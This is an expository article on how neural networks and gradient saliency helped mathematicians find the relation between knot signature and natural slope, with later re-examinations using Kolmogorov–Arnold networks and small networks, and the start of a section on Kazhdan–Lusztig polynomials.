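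Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2024) mention in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, the mathematical companion to the 2021 paper, that the public database KnotInfo lists $a$ without its sign for knots with up to 12 crossings. A network trained on the KnotInfo values would therefore have lacked the sign of the input that turned out to matter. SnapPy does compute the sign.

### The data and the network

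The main data came from a census of about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and a set of about a million knots from random diagrams with 80 crossings. SnapPy could redraw many of the random diagrams with fewer crossings. To remove duplicates, the team discarded any random knot whose invariants all matched those of an earlier one.

SnapPy failed to find the injectivity radius for 5.2% of the census knots, and the failure rate reached 7.8% in datasets of knots with more crossings. If failures were more common among knots with unusual geometry, the sample would underrepresent those knots.

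The network had three hidden layers of 300 units each. It treated each value of the signature as a separate class and was trained with a cross-entropy loss. Davies and colleagues chose the settings in advance and did not need to tune them. On held-out knots, the network gave the right signature 78% of the time, against a baseline of 25%. Its errors were never larger than 2, which is the gap between neighbouring classes because signatures are even.

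It isn't entirely clear which knots the 78% refers to. Davies and colleagues describe the data for this experiment as randomly sampled knots. Lackenby's lecture slides, *Using machine learning to formulate mathematical conjectures* (2023), describe a single pool of 2.7 million knots from the census and the random diagrams, which the team split at random into training and test sets.

### The attribution scores

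Davies and colleagues scored each input by the average absolute derivative of the loss with respect to that input. The top three were $\lambda$, $a$ and $b$, which all describe the cusp, and Gukov and colleagues call them much more significant than the rest. The injectivity radius and the short geodesics were among the next most salient. Lackenby says the quantities that later appeared in the two theorems came fourth and fifth. If he means the injectivity radius and the short geodesics, volume came sixth or lower.

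To see how stable the scores were, the team retrained the network ten times, each time with a new random start and a new split between training and test knots. The chart shows 95% confidence intervals from these runs. The intervals reflect the randomness of training, but not the effect of changing the sampling distribution or the list of inputs.

The paper also describes dividing each input by its variance instead of its standard deviation, which complicates the comparison of scores. If the network learns the same function either way, this multiplies each input's score by its standard deviation, so the method would favour inputs with a wide spread. In the random knots that the paper plots, $\lambda$ goes up to about 200, while $a$ stays roughly between −1 and 1. If their standard deviations were 30 and 0.5, the score of $\lambda$ would gain a factor of 60 over that of $a$. The code may well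 have used the standard deviation, in which case this problem would not arise.

### Two checks by retraining

A more convincing test was to train a new network on only the three cusp measurements, $\lambda$, $a$ and $b$. It was as accurate as the network with all the inputs, so the three were sufficient for that accuracy on these knots. *KAN* (2024), a later study with a different kind of network, reports 78.2% accuracy from the same three. The original paper's account of the process doesn't include a network trained on the other nine inputs, which would have tested whether the three were also necessary.

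For the other check, the team needed a quantity that no network had supplied. Lackenby and Juhász had combined the three numbers into one, the natural slope,

$$\text{slope}(K) = \operatorname{Re}(\lambda/\mu),$$

where Re means the real part and $K$ is the knot. A linear model that used only the natural slope also reached 78%. The plot of signature against slope shows a clear straight-line trend, with the signature at about half the slope.

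Two knots from the 2024 paper show how close the signature is to half the natural slope, rounded to the nearest even integer. The knot $6_1$ has a natural slope of 1.83. Half of that is 0.91, which rounds to 0, the correct signature. The knot $12a_{52}$ has a slope of −18.61. Half of that is −9.30, which rounds to −10, but the signature is −8. The original network's largest error was also 2.

The linear model's success is strong evidence that the natural slope summarises most of what the network learned. However, the two models could make different predictions despite their equal accuracy, and neither explains the 22% of knots it gets wrong on average.

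### What the scores left out

With $\mu = a + bi$, the natural slope works out to

$$\text{slope}(K) = \frac{\lambda a}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

Suppose a network has learned to return exactly half of this. Take a cusp with $\lambda = 20$, $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1.5$. Then $a^2 + b^2 = 2.5$, the slope is $10/2.5 = 4$, and the network's output is 2. The derivatives of the output are

$$\frac{a}{2(a^2+b^2)} = 0.1, \qquad \frac{\lambda(b^2-a^2)}{2(a^2+b^2)^2} = 3.2, \qquad \frac{-\lambda ab}{(a^2+b^2)^2} = -2.4$$

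with respect to $\lambda$, $a$ and $b$. These numbers rank the inputs, but nobody could read a quotient from them. In Euler's formula, the derivatives were the coefficients of the answer. Here they are different for every knot, as the next table shows for three cusps with $\lambda = 20$.

| $a$ | $b$ | Half the slope | Derivative for $\lambda$ | Derivative for $a$ | Derivative for $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
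| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 3.2 | −2.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.3 | −3.2 | −2.4 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 |

Raising $a$ increases the slope when $a$ is smaller than $b$ and reduces it when $a$ is larger. When $a$ is 0, small changes to $\lambda$ and $b$ have no effect. Averaging the absolute values of the derivatives over a million knots does not show any of this. The size of a derivative also depends on the variable's units. The derivative for $\lambda$ looks tiny, but $\lambda$ varies by tens, and doubling it from 20 to 40 raises the output from 2 to 4.

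The signed derivatives do contain a clue that the averages destroy. Multiply each derivative in the first row by its input and add the results:

$$20(0.1) + 0.5(3.2) + 1.5(-2.4) = 2 + 1.6 - 3.6 = 0.$$

The sum is zero for every cusp, as it is for any function that stays the same when we multiply $\lambda$ and $\mu$ by the same factor. Someone who had noticed this pattern in the network's derivatives would have known to look for a formula in the ratio $\lambda/\mu$. Lackenby and Juhász found the ratio in a different way.

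### How the mathematicians found the slope

After attribution had singled out the three cusp measurements, the team plotted the signature against $a$ and coloured each point by $\lambda$. They first observed, according to Lackenby's slides, that the signature and $a$ tend to have the same sign. The slope formula explains this, because $\lambda$ and $a^2 + b^2$ are always positive, so the slope has the same sign as $a$. But the relation between $a$ and the signature was not linear, and it changed with $\lambda$.

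The natural slope $s$ is defined by a path that leaves the meridian at right angles and travels straight across the torus until it meets the meridian again, usually at a different point. The path covers one longitude minus $s$ meridians. If the parallelogram is a rectangle, the path runs along the longitude and $s$ is 0. The more the parallelogram leans, the larger the absolute value of $s$.

The path from start to finish is $\lambda - s\mu$, and it is perpendicular to $\mu$. Dividing by $\mu$ rotates the picture so that the meridian lies along the real axis, which makes $\lambda/\mu - s$ purely imaginary. Its real part is zero, which gives the formula $s = \operatorname{Re}(\lambda/\mu)$.

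DeepMind's *Exploring the beauty of pure mathematics in novel ways* (2021) states that attribution guided Lackenby to discover this quantity. That seems fair if "guided" means that the scores reduced twelve inputs to three. A geometer looking at $\lambda$ and $\mu$ together would think of the parallelogram they span and its angles, but someone without that training would have had only three columns of numbers. The choice of inputs made the last step necessary. Hyperbolic geometers already used the ratio $\lambda/\mu$ to describe the shape of a cusp, and if the team had supplied its real and imaginary parts as inputs, the natural slope would have been in the table from the start.

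According to Adams, nobody had considered the natural slope as an invariant before. Davies, Juhász and colleagues mention two earlier papers that define similar-looking quantities, but these do not seem directly related to the natural slope, and neither paper connects the signature with hyperbolic geometry.

### The first conjecture and its counterexamples

Lackenby's slides give the simplest guess, that $\sigma$ is roughly a constant times the slope. To make this precise, one has to say how large the error can be, and the mathematicians allowed it to grow with the volume of the knot. The 2021 paper states the conjecture in this form: there are constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ such that every hyperbolic knot satisfies

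$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\text{vol}(K) + c_2.$$

In a talk at the Institute for Advanced Study, *The Signature and Natural Slope of Hyperbolic Knots*, Lackenby describes the conjecture as verified in millions of cases and then disproved. The evidence looked good and came from several large datasets with different sampling distributions, but finite data can never confirm constants that have to work for every knot.

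To look for counterexamples, the team built knots from braids. A braid is a set of vertical strands that cross over one another on the way down, and joining the top ends to the bottom ends gives a knot or several linked loops. The team used 4, 5 or 6 strands, wound neighbouring strands around each other 3 to 10 times in a row, and repeated the whole pattern up to ten times. This gave about 36,000 knots with far more twisting than a typical random diagram.

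Twisting makes the conjecture fail for a reason that the 2024 paper works out exactly. Draw a circle around some strands of a knot and give the whole bundle $q$ full turns. Let $\ell$ be the number of strands that pass through the circle in one direction minus the number that pass in the other. If the original knot and the circle together have a hyperbolic complement, then for large $q$, and up to an error that stays bounded,

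$$\text{slope} \approx -\ell^2 q, \qquad 2\sigma \approx \begin{cases} -\ell^2 q & \text{if } \ell \text{ is even,}\\ -(\ell^2-1)\,q & \text{if } \ell \text{ is odd.}\end{cases}$$

The slope and $2\sigma$ stay close together when $\ell$ is even, but the gap between them grows like $q$ when $\ell$ is odd. For example, 1,000 full turns on three strands running the same way give a slope near −9,000 and $2\sigma$ near −8,000. If one of the three strands runs the opposite way, $\ell$ is 1, and the slope is near −1,000 while the signature barely changes. The volume stays bounded as $q$ grows, so no choice of $c_1$ and $c_2$ works for all these knots.

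Neither the census nor the random diagrams had revealed the problem. A knot with at most 16 crossings has too few crossings for many full turns on three strands, and a random diagram is very unlikely to contain them. Adams warns that knot theory has a long history of conjectures that held for simple knots and failed for complicated ones. Lackenby lists a tendency to ignore outliers among the difficulties of machine learning, and an average over a million knots can also hide them. People found the failure here because they knew which knots to suspect.

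### The theorem

The repaired statement brings in the injectivity radius. There is a constant $c$ such that every hyperbolic knot satisfies

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}.$$

Adding more turns to a bundle of strands creates an increasingly short closed geodesic. Its length and the injectivity radius both shrink roughly like $1/q^2$, so the theorem's bound grows about as fast as $q^6$. The gap between $2\sigma$ and the slope grows only like $q$, so the bound is much larger than the actual gap in these examples.

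Nobody has determined the best value of $c$. The largest value of $|2\sigma - \text{slope}|\,\text{inj}^3/\text{vol}$ in the team's data, which came from the braids, is 0.234, so $c$ must be at least that. Davies and colleagues think 0.3 might be enough.

Even with a constant of 0.3, the theorem is much weaker than the pattern in the data. For a knot with volume 20 and injectivity radius 0.5, the right-hand side is $0.3 \times 20 \times 8 = 48$, so the theorem places the signature within 24 of half the slope. The linear model usually predicts the signature exactly. The theorem is an inequality, and a loose one for many knots, although Quanta Magazine called it a failproof formula for computing the signature. It is valuable because it holds for every hyperbolic knot, including those that no dataset would contain.

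### The idea of the proof

The proof builds a surface whose edge is the knot and reads the signature from it. In outline:

1. Let $n$ be the even integer nearest to the natural slope, and take the curve $\lambda - n\mu$ on the cusp torus. It is almost perpendicular to the meridian, which keeps it short. The exactly perpendicular path $\lambda - s\mu$ is the height of the parallelogram standing on $\mu$, so its length is the area divided by $|\mu|$. Since $|\mu|$ is always at least 1 and the area is at most twice the volume of the knot, the path is no longer than twice the volume.
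2. Divide the space outside the cusp into tetrahedra. To do this, scatter points so that the distances between neighbours are in proportion to the injectivity radius. Each point has a small ball around it with a volume of about $\text{inj}(K)^3$, and the balls don't overlap. The number of points, and therefore of tetrahedra, is at most a constant times $\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$.
3. Arrange the tetrahedra so that the curve crosses each edge on the torus at most once. Because $n$ is even, the curve is the edge of some surface in this space, though possibly a one-sided surface like a Möbius strip. The number of tetrahedra limits how complicated the surface has to be.
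4. Apply a theorem that Cameron Gordon and Richard Litherland proved in 1978. It gives the signature as $n/2$ plus a correction, and the size of the correction is at most the number of independent loops on the surface.

The signature is therefore close to $n/2$, with an error controlled by the number of tetrahedra, and $n$ is within 1 of the slope. This also shows why the natural slope is the right quantity, since it picks out the shortest curve, which is therefore the easiest to fill with a simple surface. None of this argument came from the network. For example, the power −3 comes from the volume of a small ball in three dimensions, and a ranking of inputs could not have suggested it.

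Davies, Juhász and colleagues also proved a version without the injectivity radius, in which the error is at most a constant times the volume. They correct half the slope by a term for each short closed geodesic that links the knot an odd number of times. The term's size depends on the geodesic's length and rotation, and it comes from the signature of a torus knot, a knot that lies on the surface of an ordinary doughnut. The restriction to odd linking matches the counterexamples, which work only when $\ell$ is odd.

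### Which parts attribution had pointed to

Attribution pointed clearly to $\lambda$, $a$ and $b$, which all appear in the theorem. The quotient and the factor of one half came from geometry and plots rather than from attribution. The mathematicians also introduced the volume themselves. It appears in both the false conjecture and the theorem, although it probably ranked sixth or lower.

The injectivity radius is harder to judge. Quanta Magazine reports that Lackenby and Juhász added it because their experience with similar problems suggested that something was missing. In his 2023 slides, Lackenby returns to the attribution chart under the heading "The machine knew all along!" and points out that the fourth and fifth items are the terms in the two theorems. Both accounts can be true, since the ranking was available before the theorem but the mathematicians seem to have recognised its importance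 only in hindsight.

We should be careful about reading the theorem into those lower scores. Dropping the injectivity radius and the short geodesics made no noticeable difference to accuracy, so the network had gained little from them on the sampled knots. The two inputs also overlap, as described above, which makes their neighbouring places in the ranking less of a coincidence. The theorem uses the injectivity radius to limit the error in extreme cases, which were almost absent from the data, whereas a high score means that small changes to an input affect the network's loss on typical knots. An input could easily be important in one of these ways without being important in the other.

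The version with corrected slopes also depends on whether each short geodesic links the knot an odd number of times. The team computed linking numbers for some datasets, but these numbers are not among the twelve inputs in the chart. Attribution could therefore draw attention to short geodesics in general but not identify which ones matter.

### Consequences and later use

One of several applications in the 2024 paper concerns Dehn surgery, which removes a tube around the knot and glues it back in a different way, described by a fraction $q/p$. The result is usually hyperbolic again, and topologists want to know which fractions are exceptions. An earlier theorem shows that $q/p$ is not an exception if the curve for $q/p$ on the cusp torus is longer than 6. Davies, Juhász and colleagues show that this length is at least $|p\,\text{slope}(K) + q|$, so every exceptional fraction lies within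 $6/|p|$ of $-\text{slope}(K)$.

Their example is the $(-2,3,7)$-pretzel knot, which has slope about −18.2 and signature $\sigma = -8$. Apart from the trivial surgery, which gives back ordinary space, its exceptional fractions are 16, 17, 18, 37/2, 19 and 20. These all lie near 18.2, and also near $-2\sigma = 16$. The bound in terms of the slope needs only elementary geometry. The new theorem shows that the signature, which has no obvious connection to surgery, also indicates roughly where the exceptions are.

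Another application combines the theorem with Murasugi's inequality to give a lower bound on the 4-ball genus from hyperbolic measurements alone:

$$g_4(K) \ge \tfrac14|\text{slope}(K)| - \tfrac14 c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}.$$

For a particular knot, the signature is easy to compute and gives a stronger bound on the 4-ball genus. But this seems to be the first time that hyperbolic geometry has provided any information about the 4-ball genus.

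In 2021 Davies and colleagues expected the relation between slope and signature to have many other uses in topology. So far, most of the known applications seem to come from the companion paper itself, which was published in *Geometry & Topology* in August 2024.

The natural slope may also help explain the relation between $\tau$ and the longitude length $\lambda$ that Craven and colleagues found in their 2022 search. They could predict $\lambda$ almost as well from the genus $g$ as from $\tau$, with 84.51% accuracy. The genus is the smallest number of handles on a two-sided surface in ordinary space whose edge is the knot. They knew of no link between these invariants and hyperbolic geometry. Because $|\mu|$ is at least 1, $\lambda$ is at least the absolute value of the slope. The slope is usually close to $2\sigma$, and $\sigma$ is usually close to $-2\tau$, so a knot with a large $\tau$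 tends to have a long longitude. The 2024 paper also quotes a known upper bound, $\lambda \le 4\pi g - 2\pi$. Neither inequality explains why Craven and colleagues could also predict $\lambda$ with 85% accuracy from the determinant, another classical invariant.

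## The knot result re-examined with other methods

Davies and colleagues applied one kind of network and one attribution method to the knot data. In December 2021, the month their paper appeared, Davis objected that the problem needed neither. Later researchers analyzed knot data with other networks and other ways of scoring inputs, so we can check whether $\lambda$, $a$ and $b$ still score highest.

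### Would ordinary statistics have been enough?

Davis, quoted in TechTalks' *DeepMind’s AI can untangle knots. But does it guide human intuition?*, argued that deep learning suits problems such as vision and text, where each example has many low-level inputs and no small set of them decides the answer. The knot problem had twelve inputs, of which three turned out to matter, and a simple formula connected those three to the signature. Davis could not see why anyone would choose a network with 200,000 parameters for this. He thought conventional statistics would suit the problem better, or a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that looks for the widest gap between classes.

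Williamson, a co-author of the 2021 paper, later gave advice that fits this objection. He recommends deep learning when a problem is difficult because it has many inputs rather than because the function is complex, and the knot problem had only twelve inputs.

The University of Oxford, where Lackenby and Juhász work, takes the opposite view. It says that machine learning could detect non-linear relationships, and that the discovery would have been difficult without it because there are so many knot invariants. Davies and colleagues accept that traditional methods could rediscover Euler's formula, but consider them less useful for complicated non-linear functions.

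We can check the point about non-linearity by hand for linear regression, the simplest traditional method. Mirror images have opposite signatures but the same $\lambda$ and $b$. If a knot and its mirror image are equally common in the data, the knots with any given $\lambda$ have an average signature of zero, and the same is true for $b$. A linear regression on the raw inputs would therefore give $\lambda$ and $b$ weights close to zero, and of the three it would probably have identified only $a$ as relevant.

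A statistician has several ways around this. One is to take absolute values and logarithms, because

$$\log|\text{slope}| = \log\lambda + \log|a| - \log(a^2+b^2),$$

and a regression on the logarithms would then pick up $\lambda$ easily. A decision tree could also do it. So could a logistic regression with separate weights for each value of the signature, since the classes −8 and 8 could then both favour a large $\lambda$. Another option is brute force. Twelve inputs contain only 220 sets of three, and Craven and colleagues trained networks on nearly a thousand times as many combinations in their 2022 search.

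Davis is therefore probably right that conventional methods could have found the three inputs, as long as someone went beyond a plain linear fit. But he was judging with hindsight, because the attribution had already shown that only three inputs mattered. Oxford's remark about the number of invariants applies better to an earlier stage, when the team was still looking for a promising target. A flexible model helps at that stage because it needs no adjustment for each new pair of invariants.

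Nobody seems to have published the direct test, which would apply regression, a decision tree or stepwise selection to the original twelve inputs. Regression was already in use in related work: *Narrowing the Gap between Combinatorial and Hyperbolic Knot Invariants via Deep Learning* (2022) uses it alongside neural networks and cites an earlier study by Friedl and Jackson that applied regression to hyperbolic volume. The network's part in the discovery does not weaken the theorem, as *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues.

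### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

In 2024 Ziming Liu and colleagues returned to the signature problem in *KAN*, using a design they call a Kolmogorov–Arnold network. Each connection has its own smooth function of one variable instead of a weight. Training changes the shape of these functions, and the units only add their inputs. People can plot and inspect every function.

In a toy example, Liu and colleagues trained such a network on values of $e^{\sin(\pi x)+y^2}$, starting with five units in the middle layer. During training they penalised large curves, which left four of the five units idle. Removing those four left three curves: a sine for $x$, a parabola for $y$, and an exponential applied to the sum of the first two. A reader who recognises these shapes can write down the formula.

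To show which inputs matter, the software measures the average size of each curve $\phi$ over the $N$ examples,

$$|\phi|_1 = \frac1N\sum_{s=1}^{N}\big|\phi(x^{(s)})\big|,$$

and draws small curves faintly. Liu and colleagues present this as an alternative to attribution: one can "simply stare at visualizations". However, the average size is itself an attribution score, and the drawing distorts it. The darkness of a curve is proportional to $\tanh(3|\phi|_1)$, so a curve of size 0.1 appears at 29% of full darkness, while curves of size 1 and size 5 look the same. The picture is good for spotting unused inputs but poor for comparing the important ones.

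For the signature, the network had 17 inputs, one unit in the middle and 14 outputs, one for each class. The 17 inputs probably represent the original twelve knot invariants. Eleven of these are single numbers, and the other six inputs would be yes-or-no entries for the symmetry group. The network had $17 + 14 = 31$ curves with about six adjustable parameters each, or roughly 200 in total.

### Accuracy and size

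Liu and colleagues reported 81.6% accuracy for their network, compared with 78% for the original, which they listed as having about 300,000 parameters. The new design seemed both more accurate and over a thousand times smaller.

In May 2024 SHI-Labs, a research group at Georgia Tech, published *CompactNet*, a slightly modified version of DeepMind's code, and pointed out errors in the comparison. The group found that ordinary networks could be just as small. The table shows some of the group's results beside the published ones.

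| Network | Parameters with all inputs | Accuracy, all inputs | Accuracy, three salient inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as published | 190,214 | 78% | 78% |
| Original design, SHI-Labs' run | 190,214 | 81.38% | 80.14% |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold network | about 200 | 81.6% | 78.2% |
| Two hidden layers of 50 units | 4,164 | 87.15% | 82.65% |
| Two hidden layers of 5 units | 204 | 82.19% | 81.33% |
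| Two hidden layers of 3 units, trained longer | 122 | 81.60% | 81.69% |
| One hidden layer of 2 units | 78 | 80.85% | 80.23% |

The original design gained more than three points when SHI-Labs reran it, which removes most of the Kolmogorov–Arnold network's apparent advantage. Chance also has a large effect on the smallest networks. With its original random seed and training limit, the network with two layers of three units reached only 77.72%. Liu and colleagues later added a note to their paper acknowledging that the Georgia Tech group had reached 80% with an ordinary network of 60 parameters.

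These results are the closest thing to a test of Davis's objection, and they support his point about the size of the network. The network in the last row takes two weighted sums of the inputs, applies a simple non-linear function to each, and computes the class scores from the results, which makes it only slightly more complex than logistic regression. However, its success doesn't show whether a regression would have selected the same inputs.

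In the original retraining check, three inputs did as well as all of them, but some networks in the table were less accurate with only the salient inputs. SHI-Labs' most accurate network lost 4.5 points, and a network with three layers of 50 units fell from 85.13% to 81.65%. The other inputs apparently contain some further information about the signature that the original network did not use well. Most of these figures come from single runs, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

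### Which part of the meridional translation matters most?

The Kolmogorov–Arnold network relied mostly on $a$, the real part of the meridional translation, and slightly on $b$ and $\lambda$. The other curves were faint. Gradient saliency had found the same three variables, which Chen and Jiang compare to three prominent peaks. But Liu and colleagues point out that the order was different, with $b$ first in the original scores.

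They trained networks on one input at a time and got an accuracy of 65.0% with $a$ alone and 43.8% with $b$ alone. This comparison favours $a$ from the start, because a network that receives only $b$ cannot distinguish mirror images. If mirror images are equally common, that network gets at most half of the non-zero signatures right. If we also take the original 25% baseline as the share of the most common signature, at most a quarter of the knots have signature zero. The accuracy from $b$ alone then cannot exceed 62.5%, which is below the result for $a$, however strongly the size of the signature depends on $b$.

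Gradient saliency instead measures how much a small change in $b$ matters when $a$ and $\lambda$ stay fixed. Suppose a network has learned half the natural slope, $\lambda a/(2(a^2+b^2))$, and a cusp has $\lambda = 20$ and $b = 1.2$.

| $a$ | Half the slope | Derivative for $a$ | Derivative for $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.85 | 1.85 | −4.44 |
| −0.8 | −3.85 | 1.85 | 4.44 |

The derivative for $b$ is more than twice as large as the derivative for $a$, although $b$ alone would not determine the sign of the answer. For this function, $b$ has the larger derivative when $|a|$ is between about $0.41b$ and $2.41b$, and $a$ has the larger one otherwise. Two researchers whose networks had learned the same formula could therefore rank $a$ and $b$ differently if one used derivatives and the other used single-input accuracy. Rescaling the inputs can also change the order.

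The shape of the Kolmogorov–Arnold network probably also favored $a$. All 17 curves feed into one sum, and the network assigns the signature from that sum alone. Only the inputs that change sign can separate a knot from its mirror image, and $a$ is the most informative of these. The curve for $a$ therefore has to cover a wide range, which tends to give it a large average size.

The average size of a curve is also not a very stable score. If we add 5 to the curve for $\lambda$ and subtract 5 from the curve for $b$, their sum stays the same, and so do all the predictions, but the average sizes change. The penalty on large curves discourages such offsets but doesn't rule them out.

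A follow-up paper, *KAN 2.0* (2024), criticises the measure for a different reason, which is that it looks at each connection in isolation. One of its examples is

$$y = (x_1^2+x_2^2)^2 + (x_3^2+x_4^2)^2,$$

where all four inputs are equally important by symmetry. The average sizes nevertheless ranked $x_3$ and $x_4$ above $x_1$ and $x_2$. This can happen because a network can double the curves for $x_3$ and $x_4$ and compensate in the next layer. *KAN 2.0* replaces the measure with a score that takes later layers into account, and this score rates the four inputs equally. The signature network is safe from this particular error, since all its inputs feed the same unit and any compensation would affect them equally.

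Researchers still have to choose an attribution method for these networks, even though the curves are visible, and they have since proposed other scores. *Splines-Based Feature Importance in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) defines four, including one based on how much the loss rises when an input is removed. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) uses Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over all the possible orders of adding the inputs.

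### From the three inputs to a formula

Liu and colleagues also tried to automate the step that Lackenby and Juhász had taken with geometry and plots. They trained small Kolmogorov–Arnold networks on $\lambda$, $a$ and $b$, then had software replace each learned curve with the closest match from a list of standard functions. The formula from the smallest network was 62.6% accurate, and the one from the largest was 84.0% accurate, slightly above the 83.1% they measured for the natural slope. However, the largest network's formula is a long nest of exponentials, sines and tangents, and a geometer would learn very little from it.

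They obtained a more readable formula by assuming that the answer was one polynomial divided by another:

$$\frac{4.76\,\lambda a}{6.05\,a^2 + 3.54\,b^2 + 3.09\,b}.$$

The formula's accuracy was 82.8%. When $b$ is about 1.23, the denominator equals $6.05(a^2+b^2)$ and the formula is a constant multiple of the natural slope. But the researchers already knew that the target was a quotient when they assumed that form. Someone who had only the three salient inputs would have had to think of trying a quotient.

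Another attempt used separate networks for the numerator and the denominator. Although $b$ was available, the resulting formula uses only $a$ and $\lambda$, and it was still 77.8% accurate. An input can have a large derivative yet be almost unnecessary, for example if it varies little from knot to knot or if the other inputs largely determine it.

These accuracies are hard to compare across studies. The original linear model reached 78% with the slope, and Liu and colleagues report 83.1%. SHI-Labs list 73.82% for a direct calculation with no fitted parameters, probably also based on the slope. Part of the difference may come from how each group converted the slope into an even integer.

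### A search without a chosen target

The DeepMind team had to decide which invariant to predict. With 18 quantities, including the signature, there are $2^{18} - 2 = 262{,}142$ ways to divide them into inputs and outputs. Liu and colleagues avoided the choice by looking for any function of the 18 quantities that is close to zero for every knot but not for arbitrary sets of 18 numbers.

They made fake knots by shuffling each column of the data separately. A fake knot might have the volume of one real knot and the longitude of another, so each quantity keeps its usual distribution while the relations between quantities disappear. They then trained a network to output 1 for real knots and 0 for fake ones. Its last step was fixed as

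$$g = e^{-f^2/(2w^2)},$$

with a small width $w$. Because $g$ is close to 1 only when $f$ is close to 0, a network that recognises real knots must have found a relation that they satisfy.

Liu and colleagues trained 200 networks with different random seeds and two strengths of penalty. The results fell into three groups:

- One group connected the signature with $a$ and $\lambda$. It also included two other quantities, which the researchers removed because they were related to each other.
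- Another connected the cusp volume with $\lambda$ and a part of the meridional translation. The curves were logarithms, so the relation was a product.
- The last connected the injectivity radius with the length of the short geodesic, a relation that geometers already knew.

The paper gives the cusp volume as $\lambda$ times the real part of $\mu$, but "real" must be a mistake for "imaginary", since the cusp volume is $\lambda b/2$.

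The researchers say that none of the relations was new. Still, the signature relation appeared without anyone singling out the signature, which supports the original finding. The absence of $b$ from that group also agrees with the formula that did not use it. The method is strongly limited by having only one unit before the last step, so it can find only relations of the form $g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_{18}(x_{18}) = 0$. Taking logarithms puts products in this form, but the natural slope does not fit it neatly because its sign changes and it involves a sum of squares.

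### Comparing networks by their saliency vectors

Audrey Lindsay and Fabian Ruehle used gradient saliency for another purpose in *On the Learnability of Knot Invariants* (2025). They trained separate networks to predict different invariants from the same description of a knot and asked whether the networks were sensitive to the same parts of it. Their inputs were braid words, lists of integers that record which neighbouring strands of a braid cross and in which direction. The longest word had 73 entries, and they padded the shorter ones with zeros.

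For each test knot, they took the derivative of the predicted class's output with respect to every entry. This gave one vector per network. They compared two such vectors $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

and averaged over the test knots. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths, and 0 when they are perpendicular. For $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ it is $24/25 = 0.96$.

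A separate check compared the two networks' mistakes. The score was the number of knots that both networks got wrong divided by the sum of their individual error counts, so it is 0.5 when the mistakes coincide exactly. Two networks that each misclassify 30% of knots independently would score about $0.09/0.6 = 0.15$.

By both measures, the networks for the signature, $s$, $\tau$ and the 4-ball genus were strongly similar, especially the first three. Lindsay and Ruehle conclude that the method can identify related invariants, but $s = 2\tau$ for every knot in their data. A classifier treats each value as a separate class, so predicting $s$ and predicting $\tau$ are the same task with different labels, and predicting the signature is nearly the same task.

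This makes the comparison of $s$ with $\tau$ more useful as evidence about stability. It is close to training a network twice on one problem, and the saliency vectors agreed well. Lindsay and Ruehle compared the vectors knot by knot, which is a stricter test than the confidence intervals in the 2021 paper. Those intervals describe averages over the whole dataset, which can stay the same even if the derivatives for individual knots change greatly.

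They did not report a comparison between two networks trained on the same invariant with different random seeds. Without that baseline, we cannot tell how much of the remaining difference between, for example, the signature and the 4-ball genus comes from the invariants and how much from chance. The results also do not show whether the ranking of $\lambda$, $a$ and $b$ is stable, because the inputs were braid entries. A small change to such an entry has no mathematical meaning, since the entries are whole numbers that label crossings.

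Low similarity is harder to interpret than high similarity. The networks for the determinant and the Arf invariant, which is either 0 or 1, had little in common with any of the others. But these networks had barely learned their tasks, so their saliency vectors would probably have looked unrelated even if the invariants were related. The determinant, for example, is closely related to the signature, since both come from the matrix $V + V^T$.

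## Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials and Bruhat intervals

In their other project, Davies and colleagues studied Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, which come from representation theory, the study of how symmetries act on spaces of vectors. They again trained a network and used gradient saliency. In the knot project, every knot had the same twelve measurements, so the team could average each measurement's score over a million knots. Here, each example is a graph with up to 362,880 nodes. The nodes have no names, so a node in one graph has no counterpart in the next, and the researchers needed another way to combine the scores.

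### Permutations and Bruhat intervals

A permutation is an ordering of the numbers $0, 1, \dots, N-1$, which we can write as a string such as 2301. The $N!$ permutations of these numbers form the symmetric group $S_N$. An inversion is a pair of entries in which the larger comes first, and the length of a permutation is its number of inversions. The permutation 0123 has length 0, and 2301 has length 4 because 2 and 3 both come before 0 and 1.

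A reflection $(i,j)$ swaps positions $i$ and $j$ of a permutation, counting from 0. The Bruhat graph has an edge between two permutations whenever a reflection turns one into the other, and the edge points from the longer permutation to the shorter. If a path leads from $y$ to $x$, the Bruhat interval $[x,y]$ consists of all the permutations on such paths and the edges between them.

The interval between 0213 and 2301 has ten permutations:

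| Length | Permutations |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2301 |
| 3 | 0321, 1302, 2031, 2103 |
| 2 | 0231, 0312, 1203, 2013 |
| 1 | 0213 |

The top permutation has an edge to each of the four in the row below it, and the bottom one has an edge from each of the four in the row above it. Each permutation in the two middle rows is joined to two in the other. For example, 2013 becomes 2031 when we swap its last two entries and 2103 when we swap its middle two. The top and bottom permutations therefore have four edges each, and the other eight have three.

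David Kazhdan and George Lusztig introduced their polynomials in 1979. Each pair of permutations $x$ and $y$ has a polynomial $P_{x,y}(q)$ with whole-number coefficients. In several important cases, these polynomials determine the structure of irreducible representations, the building blocks of all representations. The definition is a long recursion that starts at the identity permutation (the string in increasing order) and works outwards, and any step may need any earlier result. A computer can produce billions of these polynomials, but their properties are hard to see from the definition. Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *An interview with Christian Gaetz* gives the example of the 1979 positivity conjecture, which Ben Elias and Geordie Williamson settled only in 2014.

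The graph does reveal some of the answer. Blundell, Buesing and colleagues (2021), in *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*, the mathematical companion to this project, quote a theorem that $P_{x,y} = 1$ exactly when every node of the interval has the same number of edges. The ten-node interval fails this test, and its polynomial is $1+q$. (Davies and colleagues' description of their data places the first polynomial other than 1 in $S_5$, but this example is already in $S_4$.)

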